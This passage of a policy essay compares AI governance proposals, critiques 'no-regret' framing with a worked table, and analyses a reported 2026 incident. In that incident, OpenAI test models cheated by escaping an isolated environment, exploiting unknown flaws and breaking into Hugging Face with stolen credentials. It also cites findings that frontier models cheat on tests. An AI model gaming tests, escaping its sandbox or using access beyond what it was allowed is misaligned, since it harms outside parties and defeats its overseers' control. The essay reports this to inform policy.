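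The Institute for Law & AI calls a related approach "radical optionality." Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need later. *Radical Optionality*, a fuller statement of the idea, describes the burden on AI companies as negligible. The approach assumes a real possibility that AI will bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, so it is less neutral about the future than it looks. Someone who thinks that chance is close to zero, as Lindsay might, has less reason to pay for the preparations.

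If recurring advice is robust, people with opposite forecasts should support it. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), published in Asterisk, is an unusually good test because it brought together writers who had publicly disagreed. Some expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, possibly through superintelligence, while others expected gradual growth like that from earlier technologies. Both sides supported transparency from developers, independent audits, a government able to track AI progress, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own.

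They also agreed on preventing AI from improving itself without monitoring. NSCAI's main recommendations include nothing equivalent, so robust advice can be new. But the essay is about common ground, which makes it a poor source for policies its writers would have disagreed on.

### What a no-regret question leaves out

The Capitol forum had the same limitation. Its organizers asked what "no-regrets" actions the government could take, meaning steps worth taking however AI develops. In a background paper for the forum, Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists explained that some measures might be essential if AGI is imminent but unnecessary or even harmful if AI develops gradually. Asking for no-regrets actions excludes these measures, which are the ones for which a belief in AGI matters most.

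The table shows this selection effect with invented values for four measures. A negative number means the measure does more harm than good.

| Measure | Value if AGI arrives soon | Value if AI develops gradually | Passes a no-regret test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency power to stop a training run | 20 | −2 | No |
| Government testing center | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Contingency plans | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Academy for government technologists | −1 | 8 | No |

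Someone who gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving soon would value the emergency power at 9, the testing center at 5, the academy at 3.5 and the plans at 3. Someone who gives it a 10 percent chance would value the academy at 7.1, the testing center at 4.2, the plans at 1.4 and the emergency power at 0.2. Their first choices differ, but if an organizer asks both for no-regret measures, they will both name the testing center and the plans. The organizer may then conclude that their beliefs about AGI make no difference.

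The same question can make two groups' recommendations overlap much more than their complete lists do. Suppose each group wants 20 measures and they have eight in common. Their complete lists contain 32 different measures, so they agree on 25 percent of them. If each group names only the measures that both futures would justify, and those are the eight they share, they agree on 100 percent. The result would be the same if both groups had wanted the same 20 measures.

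A no-regret test also favors general and familiar measures. To pass, a measure has to be useful even if AI changes slowly, so it has to suit a world much like the present one, for which earlier commissions were already giving advice. Three of the federation's six options (testing, central coordination and work with allies) have counterparts in NSCAI's report. That share is no higher than the share for SCSP's memo or Gladstone's plan, so the six options don't show a strong preference for old advice. The effect is easier to see in the menu's omissions, which include a licensing agency, limits on computing, threats of sabotage and a Manhattan-style program.

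The question partly explains those gaps, but participants also thought a Manhattan Project wouldn't work. The federation wrote the six options itself after the discussion, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, and noted that participants had not necessarily endorsed them. The options are therefore weak evidence of a consensus, even before accounting for the selection effect.

Chorev and Predd pointed out a practical drawback of ruling out too much. They expected some ideas that look infeasible or unnecessary today to seem urgent and obvious in hindsight. An official who funds only no-regret measures will not have those ideas ready.

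One remedy is to test proposals against a detailed story of how events might unfold, as the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, thinks many AGI proposals fail when someone tries to describe a plausible scenario in which they help. Measures that look safe should be tested the same way. For example, a coordination office might detect a dangerous model immediately and still be useless if nobody in the government has the power to stop the model. To find out whether belief in AGI changes advice, researchers would have to ask people for everything they would recommend in each future, including measures they would regret if a different future arrived.

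### Changed technology: the models that escaped a test

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and breaking into another company's computers. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), by Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan, describes the incident.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment without internet access. The models looked for a way to cheat. They used previously unknown software flaws to move through OpenAI's network until they reached a computer with internet access. They worked out that the test answers were probably stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke in using stolen passwords and more unknown flaws. They reached some internal data and login credentials before Hugging Face stopped them. OpenAI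 apparently learned of the escape about a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack in public.

In 2021, NSCAI worried about AI that failed at its task outside the laboratory. The models in this incident were extremely capable and acted against their operators' intentions. No human told them to attack anyone, and no foreign rival was involved. The incident supports some of the AGI reports' recommendations much more than others.

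| Recommendation | Who had proposed it | Support from the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency plans for loss of control | Gladstone, RAND | Strong: models attacked an outside company without instructions |
| A system for reporting AI incidents | Gladstone, in part | Strong: the developer apparently learned of the attack from the victim |
| Oversight of models before release | Gladstone | Strong: one of the models was for internal use only |
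| Research on alignment and control | NSCAI, Gladstone, the White House | Strong: the models were skilled enough to do harm and pursued the wrong goal |
| A larger government testing center | CNAS | Moderate: it could check developers' work, but would need secure test environments of its own |
| A national program to reach AGI first | USCC, SCSP | None |
| Options for attacking foreign AGI | SCSP | None |

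The case for oversight of internal models is especially clear. Scanlon and Egan estimated that in early 2026 companies' internal models were about two months ahead of publicly available ones. The administration's framework for reviewing models before release would miss models that companies never intend to release, so Scanlon and Egan wanted the White House to extend it to powerful internal models.

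Egan's advice had changed since November 2025, when she and two colleagues published their plan for managing AI risks. That plan contained no recommendation on alignment research and treated mandatory information sharing as a fallback. Eight months later, Scanlon and Egan put alignment research first and called for mandatory incident reporting. Egan worked for the same think tank under the same president both times, and neither text's argument depends on AGI, so the incident is the most natural explanation for the change. The comparison is imperfect because the later text is a short response to one event and has a different co-author.

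The same article repeats the November plan's request for more money for the government's testing center. Scanlon and Egan suggested $59 million to $100 million a year and gave the incident as a reason, which strengthened the case for an unchanged recommendation.

Congress also had a proposal ready, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran had introduced on June 25, nearly four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. This fits Kingdon's idea that solutions can exist before a policy window opens, although a crisis doesn't guarantee a window. Signé cites Birkland's finding that this depends partly on how clear the harm is and whether organized groups are ready to act. The limited damage at Hugging Face may have made the incident easier to ignore.

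One dramatic event would be weak evidence that AI had changed in general, but Scanlon and Egan also cited broader tests. METR found that at least one in six of frontier models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that every frontier model it tested had cheated or tried to. Companies can keep incidents in their own systems secret, so the public record probably understates the problem.

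Changed technology can't be the complete explanation, because some new recommendations appeared before the abilities and failures that justify them. Gladstone proposed an incident warning system, contingency plans and oversight of development in March 2024, more than two years before OpenAI's models escaped, largely because it took AI companies' plans to build AGI seriously. The escape would have justified the same measures without any mention of AGI, but a government that waited for it to happen would have begun preparing later.
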